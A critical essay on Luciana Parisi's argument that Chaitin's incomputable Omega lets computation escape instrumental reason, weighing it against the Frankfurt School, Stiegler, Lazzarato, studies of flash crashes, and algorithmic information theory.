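# Luciana Parisi on the incomputable, instrumental reason and algorithmic capitalism

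## Instrumental reason and the critics Parisi answers

Luciana Parisi is a philosopher of media and technology whose work draws on cybernetics, information theory and evolutionary theory. Monoskop's *Luciana Parisi* lists two earlier books, of which *Contagious Architecture* (2013) deals most directly with computation. In *Instrumental Reason, Algorithmic Capitalism, and the Incomputable*, Parisi (2015) disputes a long tradition of criticism that treats computers as machinery for reducing thought to calculation for profit. She writes about algorithmic capitalism, in which automated calculation organises trade, work, credit and behaviour. Parisi grants that capital uses algorithms in the way the critics describe, but she denies that this is all they can do. In her view, computation has an indeterminacy of its own, which she finds in Omega, a number that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin defined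 and no algorithm can compute. She argues that this indeterminacy allows automated reasoning to depart from the ends that anyone sets for it.

The essay appeared as the seventh chapter of *Alleys of Your Mind*, a 2015 collection edited by Matteo Pasquinelli and published by meson press in Lüneburg. Pasquinelli proposes that error, trauma and catastrophe have had a constructive role in intelligent machines since early cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century science of feedback and control. He contends that engineers and their critics both mistakenly believed that technological rationality is deterministic. Parisi's chapter fits this theme closely, since she treats randomness as a working part of computation rather than a fault.

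### Reason as an instrument

Instrumental reason is reasoning that finds efficient means to an end without examining the end itself. A navigation app, for example, finds the quickest route to a hospital or a burglary equally well, because it does not evaluate whether the trip is worth making.

The concept of instrumental reason belongs to the Frankfurt School, the circle of philosophers and social scientists around the Institute of Social Research. In *Eclipse of Reason*, the institute's director, Max Horkheimer (1947), called it subjective reason and defined it as ultimately the ability to calculate probabilities and so fit the right means to a given end. He contrasted it with an older idea of objective reason, which he traced from Plato to German idealism. In that tradition, the world itself has a rational order, and a person's aims can be more or less reasonable by that standard. Horkheimer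 argued that once people stop believing in such an order, they can no longer use reason to rank aims, and justice and equality become only things people happen to want. If powerful groups then find a dictatorship useful, they have no rational ground for holding back except the risk to their own interests.

In *The Concept of Enlightenment*, the first chapter of *Dialectic of Enlightenment* (1947), Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno extend the charge to mathematics. They write that whatever cannot be calculated or put to use is suspect in enlightened thinking. Enlightened thinking equates thought with mathematics, until thought becomes an automatic process that imitates the machines it has produced, "so that it can finally be replaced by the machine".

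It is not obvious that calculation must serve an end, since someone might calculate for no purpose. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Max Horkheimer* reconstructs their argument, Horkheimer and Adorno equate formal reasoning with the drive to make nature calculable and treat calculability as a form of usefulness, which makes formal reasoning a kind of instrumental reason. Parisi needs to show that formal reasoning is not necessarily instrumental. If a formal procedure can produce something that nobody could have worked out from its rules, then being formal is not enough to make it a tool.

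Parisi opposes what she calls teleological finality, in which an end fixed in advance governs the course of a process. Horkheimer has a similar but distinct complaint, that reason has stopped judging ends, and a procedure with unpredictable results does not judge them either. Parisi describes automated thought as "purposeless and impersonal", and Horkheimer would probably have accepted this as a fair description of what he was criticizing.

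Parisi does not consider this reply or discuss the Frankfurt texts. She names Critical Theory as the position under review, but her reference list contains nothing by Horkheimer, Adorno or their colleague Herbert Marcuse. The omission matters because *The Concept of Enlightenment* bears directly on her case. In it, Horkheimer and Adorno write that even the insoluble and the irrational are "fenced in by mathematical theorems". They had already allowed that mathematics might find a place for what resists it, and they counted this as one more conquest.

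### Stiegler, Lazzarato and Massumi

The opponents Parisi does name are Bernard Stiegler and Maurizio Lazzarato. Stiegler, a French philosopher, brings the Frankfurt School into the debate indirectly. His *States of Shock* (2015) takes up Horkheimer and Adorno's 1944 warning that industrial society turns reason into rationalization, and the Los Angeles Review of Books' *Daring to Hope for the Improbable* counts their *Dialectic of Enlightenment* among his key texts.

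Stiegler takes his central term, proletarianization, from Marx, but uses it to mean a loss of knowledge rather than a lack of property in the means of production. Consumers can suffer this loss as well as workers. In *Pharmacology of Desire*, he describes technologies and industries that exist to control what consumers do. He argues that they disturb the ties between generations on which desire has always depended, so badly that they endanger the economic system itself. In *For a Neganthropology of Automatic Society*, he dates a further stage from 1993, when the World Wide Web began to open networked reading and writing to everyone, and calls the result an era of "systemic stupidity". His language can be very dramatic. A review in Philosophy Now quotes him on European policy that subjects universities to the market: "it is thought itself that will have been destroyed".

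Parisi argues that thinking and feeling now drive profit, and that capital captures them by converting desire and knowledge into probabilities, written in zeros and ones. A streaming service that picks the next song by how likely the listener is to click on it would be an example, since it represents the listener's taste only as a number.

The summary is fair but incomplete, because Stiegler also had a more hopeful side. In *Conference at Northwestern by Bernard Stiegler*, he calls writing and its successors *pharmaka*, at once poisons and remedies, because the same techniques support both the care people take of themselves and the calculation on which capitalism grew. Parisi rejects this view separately, near the end of her essay. She objects that it assumes a common ground on which knowledge and capital, or philosophy and technology, can each turn into the other, and she suspects that automation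 has become indifferent to the human qualities Stiegler hopes to rescue. The general charge that critics see only reduction in computing therefore only partly applies to him.

According to Parisi, the Italian sociologist and philosopher Lazzarato argues in *The Making of the Indebted Man* (2012) that finance, rather than knowledge, has hegemony over the production of value, and that thought is subordinate to finance. He therefore considers the relation between creditor and debtor the most universal power relation today, one that reaches every class, including people who own nothing. Automation supplies the credit reports, assessments and databases through which this power operates. Such measurement can govern people without giving them orders. For example, people who expect a lender to look at their credit score adjust their spending and borrowing beforehand.

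For Lazzarato, this apparatus is a logic of signs that always works to capture a life's open possibilities, turning them into quantities and then into predictable scenarios. Parisi disputes that it must always do this. She accepts that automated measurement sustains government through debt, but she doesn't conclude that automation is inherently reductive, because that would make true by definition a claim that a closer look at the technique might disprove.

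She is closer to Brian Massumi, a Canadian philosopher whose 2007 essay on pre-emption she partly follows. Parisi summarizes pre-emption as the calculation of tendencies that are not yet definite possibilities. It works on the interval between one piece of data and the next, and it turns the point where calculation used to fail into a source of profit. She adds that such calculation no longer relies on existing or past data, which is hard to accept literally because engineers fit credit models and fraud filters to past records. A more defensible version would be that the calculated event has not happened yet, and that acting on the forecast changes what happens. For example, a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it.

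If firms already make money from the unknown, as Massumi argues, then critics cannot rely on the common defence that uncertainty, intuition and feeling are beyond the reach of calculation. Parisi draws this conclusion, which sets her apart from critics who respond to the computer by appealing to affect.

### Formal and real subsumption

Parisi places these changes in history using two terms from Marx. In "Results of the Immediate Process of Production", a draft chapter for *Capital*, Marx distinguished two ways capital takes over work. Under formal subsumption, an employer takes charge of the work without changing how it is done. Weavers who used to sell their own cloth, for example, now earn a wage from a merchant, using the same looms and skills, and the merchant gains mainly by making them work longer. Under real subsumption, capital replaces the old method with machinery, applied science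 and a new division of tasks, and gains from greater output per hour.

Parisi matches formal subsumption to applying fixed rules that format society according to preexisting ideas. She matches real subsumption to the interactive paradigm, in which computing keeps adapting to input from its surroundings while it runs. She contrasts this paradigm with the machine Alan Turing described in 1936, which follows preset instructions step by step. A payroll program is close to Turing's model. A navigation app that reroutes drivers using traffic data from their own phones belongs to the interactive paradigm. Parisi links Turing's machine to the closed feedback loops of early cybernetics, and interactive systems to a later cybernetics whose loops stay open to the environment.

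Parisi uses "formal subsumption" and "real subsumption" quite differently from Marx. His distinction depends on who controls the labour and whether capital has changed how the work is done, not on whether the rules are rigid or flexible. A power loom, which repeats its motions without variation, is a model case of real subsumption in his sense, but by Parisi's criterion a mechanism that applies fixed rules would count as formal. Formal subsumption in Marx also leaves existing ways of working largely unchanged, while in Parisi it is the phase that forces society into a mould. She also applies real subsumption to language, feeling, desire and thought as well as to labour. These differences don't make her history of automation false, but Marx's theory gives it little support, so it has to be judged separately as a claim about how computing and capitalism changed together.

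Parisi concedes a good deal to the critics. The interactive paradigm, she says, brings novelty into calculation as an external variable, mainly to anticipate or pre-empt a response. She calls it only "semi-dynamic" and agrees that it has enslaved cognitive and affective capacities and set up a financial government based on debt. She therefore cannot rest her case on adaptive software. If everything new in computing came from users and their surroundings, a critic could answer that the machine only processes what people put into it. Parisi looks instead for a dynamic inside calculation that does not depend on how anybody uses the result.

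### The trading example

Parisi opens the essay with a case of automation that already seems too fast for its users to keep up with. In September 2013 Neil Johnson and colleagues published "Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time", a study of financial markets after the spread of high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell within milliseconds. Parisi says the article appeared in *Nature*, but in her reference list she correctly cites *Scientific Reports*, a different journal from the same publisher.

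Johnson's group worked with stock prices recorded to the millisecond. Levine, Hale and Floridi (2017), in *The October 2014 United States Treasury bond flash crash*, report 18,520 "mini flash crashes" between 2006 and 2011, which is a dozen or more a day at about 250 trading days a year. The term covers any sudden rise or fall in which a stock's price moves in the same direction at least ten times in a row, by more than 0.8 per cent, within 1.5 seconds. The group also found that these events become much more common at timescales shorter than human response times, and took this as a sign that machines were responsible. Parisi says people need about a second to recognise a danger and react.

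The group was fairly careful about the 2008 crash. It reported a correlation between the spread of these events and the financial collapse, and Levine and colleagues quote its suggestion that there "may indeed be a degree of causality" between cascades of such events and global instability. *Modeling systemic risks in financial markets* (2013) goes a little further with the same data and suggests that many microscopic fractures might add up to a large meltdown.

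Parisi reports the link between the extreme events and the 2008 crisis only as a correlation, but she states as a finding that algorithms caused the events. Later work casts doubt on that finding. In *Impact and recovery process of mini flash crashes*, Braun, Fiegen and colleagues (2018) found that in at least 60 per cent of events the largest part of the price change came from a single market order, an instruction to trade at once at the best price available. This can be explained without feedback among algorithms. Large orders also become more likely in a financial crisis, and the number of events rises with them, so the correlation may exist because the crisis led to more events.

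Henrichs, Heckens and Guhr (2025), in *Ultrafast Extreme Events*, extended the analysis to 100 heavily traded US stocks in each of two later years, counting 526 events in 2014 and 1,461 in 2021. The gap between the best buying and selling prices tended to widen before an event began, and the largest jumps coincided with small trading volumes. Both findings suggest a brief shortage of standing orders, which both human traders and programs can cause by cancelling orders. On 28 January 2021 alone they counted 492 events, 444 of them in American Airlines shares. They attribute that week's surge to a short squeeze, in which investors who had bet on falling prices rushed to buy shares back, but they do not rule out other mechanisms.

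Some evidence still supports the worry about wider damage. Levine and colleagues counted 13 mini flash crashes in the stock market in the three minutes before a flash crash in US Treasury bonds on 15 October 2014, compared with an average of 2.5 in the same three minutes on the ten preceding weekdays. They argue that the small crashes contributed to the large one, but admit that they cannot show direct cause and effect.

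The trading example supports Parisi on speed, because some market events end before a person could intervene, whether a person or a program caused them. But a very fast program may still be following its instructions exactly. Parisi calls the trading ecology a point of departure and says that finance is not her specific concern. She turns to Chaitin's mathematics to argue that algorithms can exceed their instructions.

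## The incomputable in mathematics: from the halting problem to Omega

Omega belongs to a line of work on what people can and cannot achieve by following rules mechanically. Kurt Gödel began it in 1931, Alan Turing continued it in 1936, and Chaitin added Omega in the 1970s. Parisi's claim that randomness works inside computation draws on all three.

### Gödel and Turing

In the early twentieth century the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to derive all of mathematics from a finite list of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof. Every mathematical truth would follow from them by fixed rules, and a machine could check each proof. Gödel showed that this is impossible even for the arithmetic of whole numbers. Raatikainen's *On the Philosophical Relevance of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* states his result with J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 improvement. It applies to any formal theory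 that includes elementary arithmetic and is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a statement and its denial. Every such theory is incomplete: it can neither prove nor refute some statements.

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a number, so that statements about proofs became statements about numbers. He then constructed an arithmetical statement that amounts to "This statement is unprovable". A theory that proved it would prove a falsehood. So if the theory proves only truths, it cannot prove the statement, which is therefore true. Mathematicians can add the statement as a new axiom, but the enlarged theory will have another true statement that it cannot prove.

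Turing's machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one step at a time. Turing showed that one such machine, a universal machine, can run the program of any other. The halting problem is to decide, for any program, whether it ever stops. The answer is easy to find for a program that counts to ten, but no algorithm can find it for all programs.

Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, give the usual short proof. The proof assumes that there is a program H that always decides correctly whether a given program halts on a given input. A programmer could then use H to write a program Q that takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would halt when run on its own text. If it would, Q loops forever; otherwise, Q halts. When Q is run on its own text, it therefore halts if and only if it does not halt.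 This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

Turing's paper doesn't contain this argument, or even the word "halt". His machines were meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number, and he proved that no algorithm can decide certain closely related questions about them. Stephen Kleene published the halting argument in 1952 and Martin Davis named the problem in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu still think it reasonable to give Turing qualified credit.

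The result rules out a single method for deciding whether any given program halts, but people can still settle the question for many individual programs. If a program halts, running it for long enough will show that it does. The difficulty is knowing when to give up on one that is still running. A time limit removes this difficulty, because running a program for a trillion steps shows whether it halts within a trillion steps. Chaitin (2006), in *The Halting Probability Omega*, therefore calls the halting problem a conceptual problem and not a practical limitation.

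Incompleteness follows from Turing's result. If a theory could prove, for every program, either that it halts or that it doesn't, a computer could solve the halting problem by working through all possible proofs until it reached the answer.

### Program-size complexity

Chaitin defined the program-size complexity of an output as the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a short program that repeats "01" can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no pattern that would let a much shorter program produce it, and this lack of pattern is called algorithmic randomness.

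Most strings are random in this sense. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ programs shorter than n − 10 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

Proving that a particular string is random is much harder. Chaitin showed that for every sufficiently strong theory whose theorems are true, there is a number c such that the theory cannot prove that any particular string has complexity above c, even though infinitely many strings do. Suppose a program searches the theory's proofs for one showing that a particular string has complexity above c, and then prints that string. If c is larger than the program's own length and the search succeeds, the program prints a string that no program of length c or less can print. This is impossible, so the search never finds such a proof.

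### Defining Omega

Suppose that a computer receives its program one bit at a time, and that someone tosses a fair coin for each bit. Omega is the probability that the computer eventually halts. Since any particular program of |p| bits comes up with probability 2^(−|p|), the definition is:

Ω = the sum of 2^(−|p|) over all programs p that halt.

For Omega to be a probability, programs must be self-delimiting, which means that no valid program is the beginning of a longer valid one. Programmers could ensure this by ending every program with an END command that appears nowhere else. Without such a rule, the sum that defines Omega can exceed 1. If 0, 1 and 00 were all halting programs, for example, the sum would be at least 1/2 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 5/4.

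*On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability* (Salehi, 2023) argues that Omega is not a probability even with this rule, because a finite string chosen at random is often not a program. This is a fair objection to describing Omega as the share of programs that halt. It doesn't seem to affect the coin-tossing definition, which *Aspects of Chaitin's Omega* (Barmpalias, 2018) also uses. In that definition, the tosses continue for as long as the machine needs more bits, and a machine that never receives a complete program counts as not halting.

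For example, suppose that only the programs 00, 010 and 1100 halt on a toy machine. The machine's halting probability is 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 = 7/16, or .0111 in binary, where the places after the point stand for halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths.

Now suppose someone knows only the first three bits, .011, so the halting probability is at least 3/8 but less than 1/2. The person runs all possible programs side by side and, whenever one halts, adds its probability to a running total. If 1100 halts first and then 00, the total is 5/16, which is below 3/8, so at least one more program must halt. When 010 halts, the total reaches 7/16. Any further program of up to three bits would add at least 1/8 and take the total past 1/2, which the known bits rule out. Every other program of up to three bits, such as 100, must therefore run forever.

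The same method works for any number of bits, so the first N bits of a halting probability are enough to work out which programs of up to N bits halt. The toy number is easy to compute because it is an ordinary fraction. Chaitin's results concern universal machines, which can run any algorithm, and only the halting probability of a universal machine is a true Omega.

### What mathematicians have proved about Omega

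A program must be about N bits long to produce the first N bits of Omega. If a much shorter program could do it, a slightly extended version could use those bits to identify every halting program of up to N bits, collect their outputs and print the first string not among them. The extended program would still be much shorter than N bits, but it would print a string of complexity greater than N, which is impossible.

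A similar limit applies to theories. If an N-bit program can list all the theorems of a theory, the theory can determine at most N + c bits of Omega, where c is a constant that depends on the machine and may be very large.

A computer can nevertheless approach Omega from below. Chaitin's *Irreducible Complexity in Pure Mathematics* describes a procedure that, at stage K, runs every program of up to K bits for K seconds and adds up the probabilities of those that have halted. The totals rise towards Omega. A mathematician can calculate how large the remaining error is at each step when approximating π, but not when approximating Omega. The number of stages needed to get the first N bits right grows faster than any computable function of N.

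Omega is a family of numbers, because its value depends on the machine or programming language used to define it. Robert Solovay constructed a universal machine for which ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, cannot determine a single bit of Omega. In *Chaitin Ω numbers, Solovay machines, and Gödel incompleteness*, Calude (2002) extended this result by showing that every Omega is the halting probability of some universal machine for which ZFC can determine no bits beyond an initial run of 1s. What ZFC can prove about an Omega therefore depends on how a machine defines the number, as well as on the number itself.

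### Incomputable, random, unpredictable and unprovable

Omega's bits are incomputable and algorithmically random, and any given theory can prove the values of only finitely many of them. These three properties are distinct from one another and from the everyday unpredictability of complicated software, though they are easily confused.

A number can be incomputable without being random. One example is the number whose Nth binary digit records whether the Nth program halts. No algorithm can produce it, since that would solve the halting problem, but Chaitin points out that it is highly redundant. If we know how many of 1,000 programs halt, a count that fits into ten bits, we can find out which ones do by running them all until that many have stopped, since the rest never will. An infinite random sequence is always incomputable, but a finite random string is computable because a program can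 simply contain the whole string and print it.

Algorithmic randomness also differs from chance. Once the machine is fixed, so is every bit of Omega. Raatikainen (2000), in *Algorithmic Information Theory and Undecidability*, stresses that a deterministic trial-and-error procedure can generate Omega. The procedure guesses each bit and revises the guess a finite number of times until it is right, but nobody can tell which revision is the last. Raatikainen considers it a serious weakness that the definition of algorithmic randomness counts such a sequence as random. One could reply that the definition is only meant to capture a lack of pattern, but then it does not support the idea that Omega's bits are undetermined.

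Software can be unpredictable in practice without being incomputable or random. Players may be unable to predict the output of a video game's random-number generator, yet a short program given the same starting value reproduces it exactly. The same can be true of trading programs.

Unprovability is relative to a theory. Any single bit of Omega is trivially computable, because either "print 0" or "print 1" will produce it. There may be no proof in a given theory of which program is correct, but a theory with more axioms may supply one.

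### Chaitin's philosophy and Raatikainen's objections

Gottfried Leibniz held that everything true is true for a reason, and in mathematics the reason is usually a proof. In *Epistemology as Information Theory*, Chaitin (2005) argues that the bits of Omega violate this principle because they are "true for no reason (no reason simpler than themselves)". The only general way to prove what they are is to assume something equally complicated.

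Chaitin concludes that mathematics is quasi-empirical, a term he takes from the philosopher Imre Lakatos. Physicists adopt a law because it explains many observations, and he thinks mathematicians should sometimes adopt an unproved axiom because it has many useful consequences. He admits that he hasn't made an "absolutely watertight case" for this.

Much of the argument depends on the words in brackets. Raatikainen, in *interpretation of Chaitin's work*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, objects that many beautifully simple theorems follow only from axioms more complex than they are, and that it would be "quite preposterous" to say they are true for no reason. This seems right for individual statements. Chaitin's claim is stronger for long runs of Omega's bits, which no much smaller set of axioms can yield, but this shows only that the bits can't be compressed.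 Equating having a reason with being compressible takes a further philosophical argument.

Raatikainen's best-known objection concerns Chaitin's earlier theorem about the number c. Chaitin wanted to measure the power of axioms by their information content, and suggested that ten pounds of axioms could not yield a twenty-pound theorem. *The Goedel's legacy* (2012) reports the logician Torkel Franzén's counterexample to this claim, taken literally. The single axiom that everything equals itself proves "n = n" for every number n, however complex n is. Salehi recounts that Chaitin retreated in 1992 to the narrower claim that axioms cannot prove a specific object to be substantially more complex than the axioms.

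Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, argues that even the limit in this narrower claim does not measure a theory's power. The limit depends on how one numbers the possible programs, and for any given theory he shows how to choose a numbering that makes the limit zero. A weak theory of arithmetic and full set theory can then have exactly the same limit. Chaitin's theorem still holds, since for a fixed machine the limit is at most the theory's complexity plus a constant, but a stronger theory need not get any closer to that bound.

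Some logicians still hope to rescue part of Chaitin's interpretation. In *Revisiting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, Porter (2021) proposes a new strategy based on later refinements of the theorem. However, Salehi quotes him as calling his version "significantly weaker" than Chaitin's full principle.

Raatikainen also disputes Chaitin's description of Omega as an extreme case of undecidability. Someone who could solve the halting problem could compute Omega, but still could not decide, for every program, whether it halts on infinitely many inputs.

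### The Riemann hypothesis as a candidate axiom

The Riemann hypothesis has been an unusually clear test of Chaitin's proposal for new axioms. Bernhard Riemann put it forward in 1859, and it concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. These points carry detailed information about how the prime numbers are distributed. In *Thoughts on the Riemann Hypothesis* (2003), Chaitin called the hypothesis an excellent candidate for a new axiom and asked what would follow if there were no proof. His 2006 list of examples included "various versions" of it, alongside the P ≠ NP conjecture from computer science and projective determinacy, an axiom of set theory.

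He recognised that nobody could first prove the hypothesis undecidable and then adopt it. If it were false, a computer could eventually confirm that a zero was in the wrong place, so a proof that it was undecidable would also prove it true.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's AI model Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines long and written for Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified both the statement and the proof of the classical hypothesis (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). According to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the proof also covers the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. It does not cover every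 wider version, so some of what Chaitin may have had in mind in 2006 remains unproved.

Chaitin wrote that a provable axiom is really a theorem, so the versions now proved are no longer candidates for new axioms. Rubinstein found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it needed no new principle of the kind Chaitin proposed. This is consistent with incompleteness, which never implied that the Riemann hypothesis in particular was unprovable. The proof does count against Chaitin's more informal suggestion, quoted in *The Goedel's legacy*, that problems may have stayed unsolved for centuries because mathematicians' axioms were incomplete. The Riemann hypothesis went unproved for 167 years even though the existing axioms were sufficient to prove it.

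## Parisi's claim that randomness works inside computation

Parisi first made the claim in *Contagious Architecture* (2013), about algorithms in architecture and interaction design. She argued that algorithms are a mode of thought in their own right and that incomputable quantities underlie their step-by-step processing. Her main philosophical source was Alfred North Whitehead, who held that the world consists of events rather than lasting things. Each event, or "actual occasion", takes in what already exists and settles something that was still open. If a running program is such an event, something in it must be open until it runs.

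In 2014 Parisi and the philosopher M. Beatrice Fazi wrote an essay together that identified this open element with the incomputable. Díaz Alva (2023), in *Technics and Contingency*, quotes their view that the incomputable, once an external limit, "has now become internalized in the sequential arrangement of algorithms". Parisi repeated the sentence almost word for word in 2015, as part of a longer argument:

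1. Critics assume that a program's instructions already contain its output, so a computer can only repeat what people put into it.
2. For Turing, the incomputable was an outer limit, and computation stopped where it began.
3. Chaitin moved this limit inside. The output of every computation is greater than its input, and the difference is algorithmic randomness.
4. Because of this randomness, processing revises its own rules.
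5. Computation therefore has no end fixed in advance, and so escapes teleological finality.

Some critics do make the assumption Parisi starts from, that a program's instructions already contain its output. Díaz Alva quotes Massumi's 2002 description of digital processing as "Step after ploddingly programmed step", and cites Emma Stamm's claim that outputs cannot go beyond the predetermined structure of their encoding. But instructions can "contain" an output either by determining it, so that a second run on the same input gives the same result, or by letting someone work out the result without running the program. Most programs do the first, but many do not do the second. Parisi wants to deny that the instructions determine the output, but most of her evidence shows only that people cannot foresee it.

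Her description of Turing is also slightly off. A computer working on an incomputable task usually runs forever instead of reaching a border and stopping. Chaitin explains this with Turing's example, which lists all the programs that print the digits of a number, then builds a new number by changing the Nth digit of the Nth program's output. The new number differs from every number on the list, so no program can print it. It looks easy to compute, but some programs on the list never reach their Nth digit, and a computer running one of them cannot always detect that the digit will never come.

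Chaitin notes that a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is incomputable with probability one. The computable numbers form a list, so one can cover the first with an interval of length ε/2, the second with one of length ε/4, and so on. The intervals have a total length of ε, which can be as small as one likes. Parisi appeals to the complexity of the real numbers when she argues that finite axioms cannot ground reason. But a computer's memory only ever holds a finite string, never all the digits of an incomputable number, and every finite string has a program that prints it.

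### Does the output exceed the input?

Parisi attributes to Chaitin the principle that output is always greater than input. If "greater" means longer, this is only sometimes true. A short program can print a million zeros, but a program that adds up a million numbers prints only their total.

A long output from a short program is also the opposite of what Chaitin means by randomness. In his sense, an output is random when the shortest program for it is about as long as the output itself, so a random output lacks the surplus that Parisi calls randomness. Chaitin compares a scientific theory to a program that produces the data, and thinks a theory explains the data only if it is much shorter than the data. He takes the idea from Leibniz, who imagined someone scattering spots of ink on a sheet of paper. Some equation will always pass through all the spots, but they obey a law only if the equation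 is simple. The million zeros obey a very simple law, so they are far from random in Chaitin's sense.

If "greater" refers to program-size complexity, the principle is false for every ordinary program. Write K for program-size complexity, |p| for the length of the program and |x| for the length of its input. Then:

K(output) ≤ |p| + |x| + a small allowance for joining the two.

This is because the program and its input together already produce the output, so the shortest way to produce it cannot be longer than the two combined.

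Parisi writes near the end of the essay that the more computation calculates, the more patternless information it creates. This can be true in a very weak sense. Anyone can reproduce the state of a computer after T steps from the program, the input and the number T, and writing T down takes about log₂ T bits. The limit on the state's complexity therefore rises by about one bit each time the running time doubles. After a trillion steps it has risen by about 40 bits. A short program without input would need around 2^1,000,000 steps to reach a state with a million bits of complexity.

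Parisi calls the supposed growth of data "entropic", which suggests a physical process. The mathematician Giuseppe Longo warns against this kind of reasoning in *Information at the Threshold of Interpretation* (2019), pointing out that the formulas for information and thermodynamic entropy look alike but describe quantities with different physical dimensions. A computer produces at least a known minimum amount of entropy when it erases a bit, but it gives this off as heat, which adds nothing to the data.

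### Omega and the running program

Omega is a sum over all the halting programs of a universal machine, so no single program contains it. A program that prints a million zeros and halts contributes one term to the sum, but running it does not store Omega in the computer's memory.

Parisi also wrongly says that the name Omega refers to the probability that "this number is infinite". Omega is the probability that a program chosen by coin tosses halts. It is less than 1, and only its digits go on forever, as the digits of one third do. The mistake matters because she then treats Omega as evidence that the starting conditions of a simulation can be infinite.

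Parisi's opening example, high-frequency trading, illustrates the incomputable poorly. A trading program has to act within milliseconds, and the halting problem no longer arises once there is a time limit, as Chaitin points out in the paper she cites.

### Rules that change themselves

Programs can rewrite their own code, and learning systems adjust millions of internal numbers as they train. In both cases, earlier instructions specify how to make the changes. Without outside input, the original program and its data determine every later revision, even if the final version looks strange to the programmer.

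New information can enter a computation through prices, clicks, sensor readings or a physical source of random numbers. This is the interactive paradigm, and Parisi says it is crucial to distinguish it from her own account. Her claim requires new information that arises inside the computation, but a closed program produces none and an open one receives it from outside.

She does not always keep the two apart. Her examples of machines that go beyond their programmed memory include expert systems that extract data from the web, which is plainly an outside source. She also locates the growing volume of "incomputable data" in online and interactive computation. Later she gave interaction a much larger role. *Introduction* (Fazi, 2021) summarises an article in which Parisi draws on ludics, the logician Jean-Yves Girard's approach to formal logic as an interaction between rules. Interaction seems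 a more promising starting point, although it gives up the sharp contrast on which the 2015 argument depends.

Even if a program revised its rules in a way that nothing had determined, its goal could still be fixed. A chess program that trains by playing against itself may change how it evaluates almost every position, but its goal is still to win.

### The Unique Games proof

The best defence of Parisi is that she is doing speculative philosophy. She says her thoughts are at an early stage, and she borrows the practice of asking "what if" questions from the philosopher Isabelle Stengers. A philosopher can use a theorem as a model for a new concept without claiming to deduce the concept from it. I accept this defence for much of the essay, but not where Parisi makes claims about every computation and presents them as Chaitin's findings.

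Parisi is right that following rules does not make results foreseeable. Chaitin settles a time-limited question by patiently running the program, so he does not know the answer beforehand. Longo also cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no general algorithm can prove programs correct, although engineers can verify many particular ones.

A recent proof shows how far this point extends. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results found by AI, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. A unique game is a puzzle in which variables are linked in pairs, and choosing a value for one variable in a pair leaves exactly one permitted value for the other. The computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that it is NP-hard to distinguish puzzles in which nearly all the links can be satisfied from those in which almost none can. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem whose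 solutions a computer can check quickly.

In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) reports that the proof came with a Lean certificate and that apparently no human had yet understood it. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In messages he quotes on his blog, *Shtetl-Optimized*, she says the proof recursively constructs a "completely new bizarre code", which she calls "some alien craziness". Such codes turn information into longer strings that are easier to test. This one differs from the two she compares it with, the long code and the short code.

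This counts against critics who equate rule-following with repetition. Every step of the proof follows by fixed rules, yet the construction was new to a specialist. The result was less surprising. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists rushed to publish their own milestone while rumours of the AI proof circulated. Moshkovitz still thinks a proof may exist that uses a more natural code.

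However, the example does not support Parisi's explanation. A short program could go through all possible Lean proofs in order of length and print the first one that establishes the conjecture. It would take impossibly long in practice, but it would eventually halt, because a proof exists. Its output would have low program-size complexity, since a short program produces it, yet the proof might still baffle every expert. A proof can therefore be new to everyone without being algorithmically random, and the difficulty lies in the amount of computation needed to find it.

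Khot's conjecture also fixed the proof's end in advance by specifying what it had to establish. Moshkovitz found the proof's means alien, whereas the thought Parisi calls "alien" has different ends from organic thought.

### Other accounts of contingency in computing

Fazi kept the idea of internal contingency but dropped randomness from it. *Machines That Create* (Fazi 2024) restates the argument of her 2018 book *Contingent Computation*. She bases internal contingency on Gödel's incompleteness and Turing's incomputability, and says it is "not randomness, unpredictability, unknowability, chaos, irrationality or chance". In passages from the book that Díaz Alva quotes, she argues that one can always add more axioms to a formal system and more steps to a calculation, so formal procedures never exhaust the infinity they involve. A program can therefore be contingent while following its rules.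 It produces something new by carrying out its own process, and in this sense all computation is generative.

Fazi's version avoids Parisi's mistakes about output and self-revision, but it has the same trouble moving from a claim about programs as a whole to a claim about each one. A program that adds two and two halts after a few steps, and undecidable questions about other programs leave nothing undecided in that sum. Fazi could reply that she is describing what computation is, not how surprising its results are. But then a payroll program is as generative as one that finds a new proof, and her account doesn't answer a critic who complains that payroll software only repeats its instructions.

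Díaz Alva usefully distinguishes the "externality thesis", which traces contingency to the world around computers, from the "internality thesis", which places it in computing itself. He also distinguishes three senses of contingency: malfunction, unpredictability and the production of something new in reality. Parisi explicitly rules out malfunction. Her trading example shows unpredictability at most, but her conclusion requires the production of something new, and she gives no good argument for moving from one to the other. Díaz Alva does not press this objection, and he repeats without question her account of data growing from input to output.

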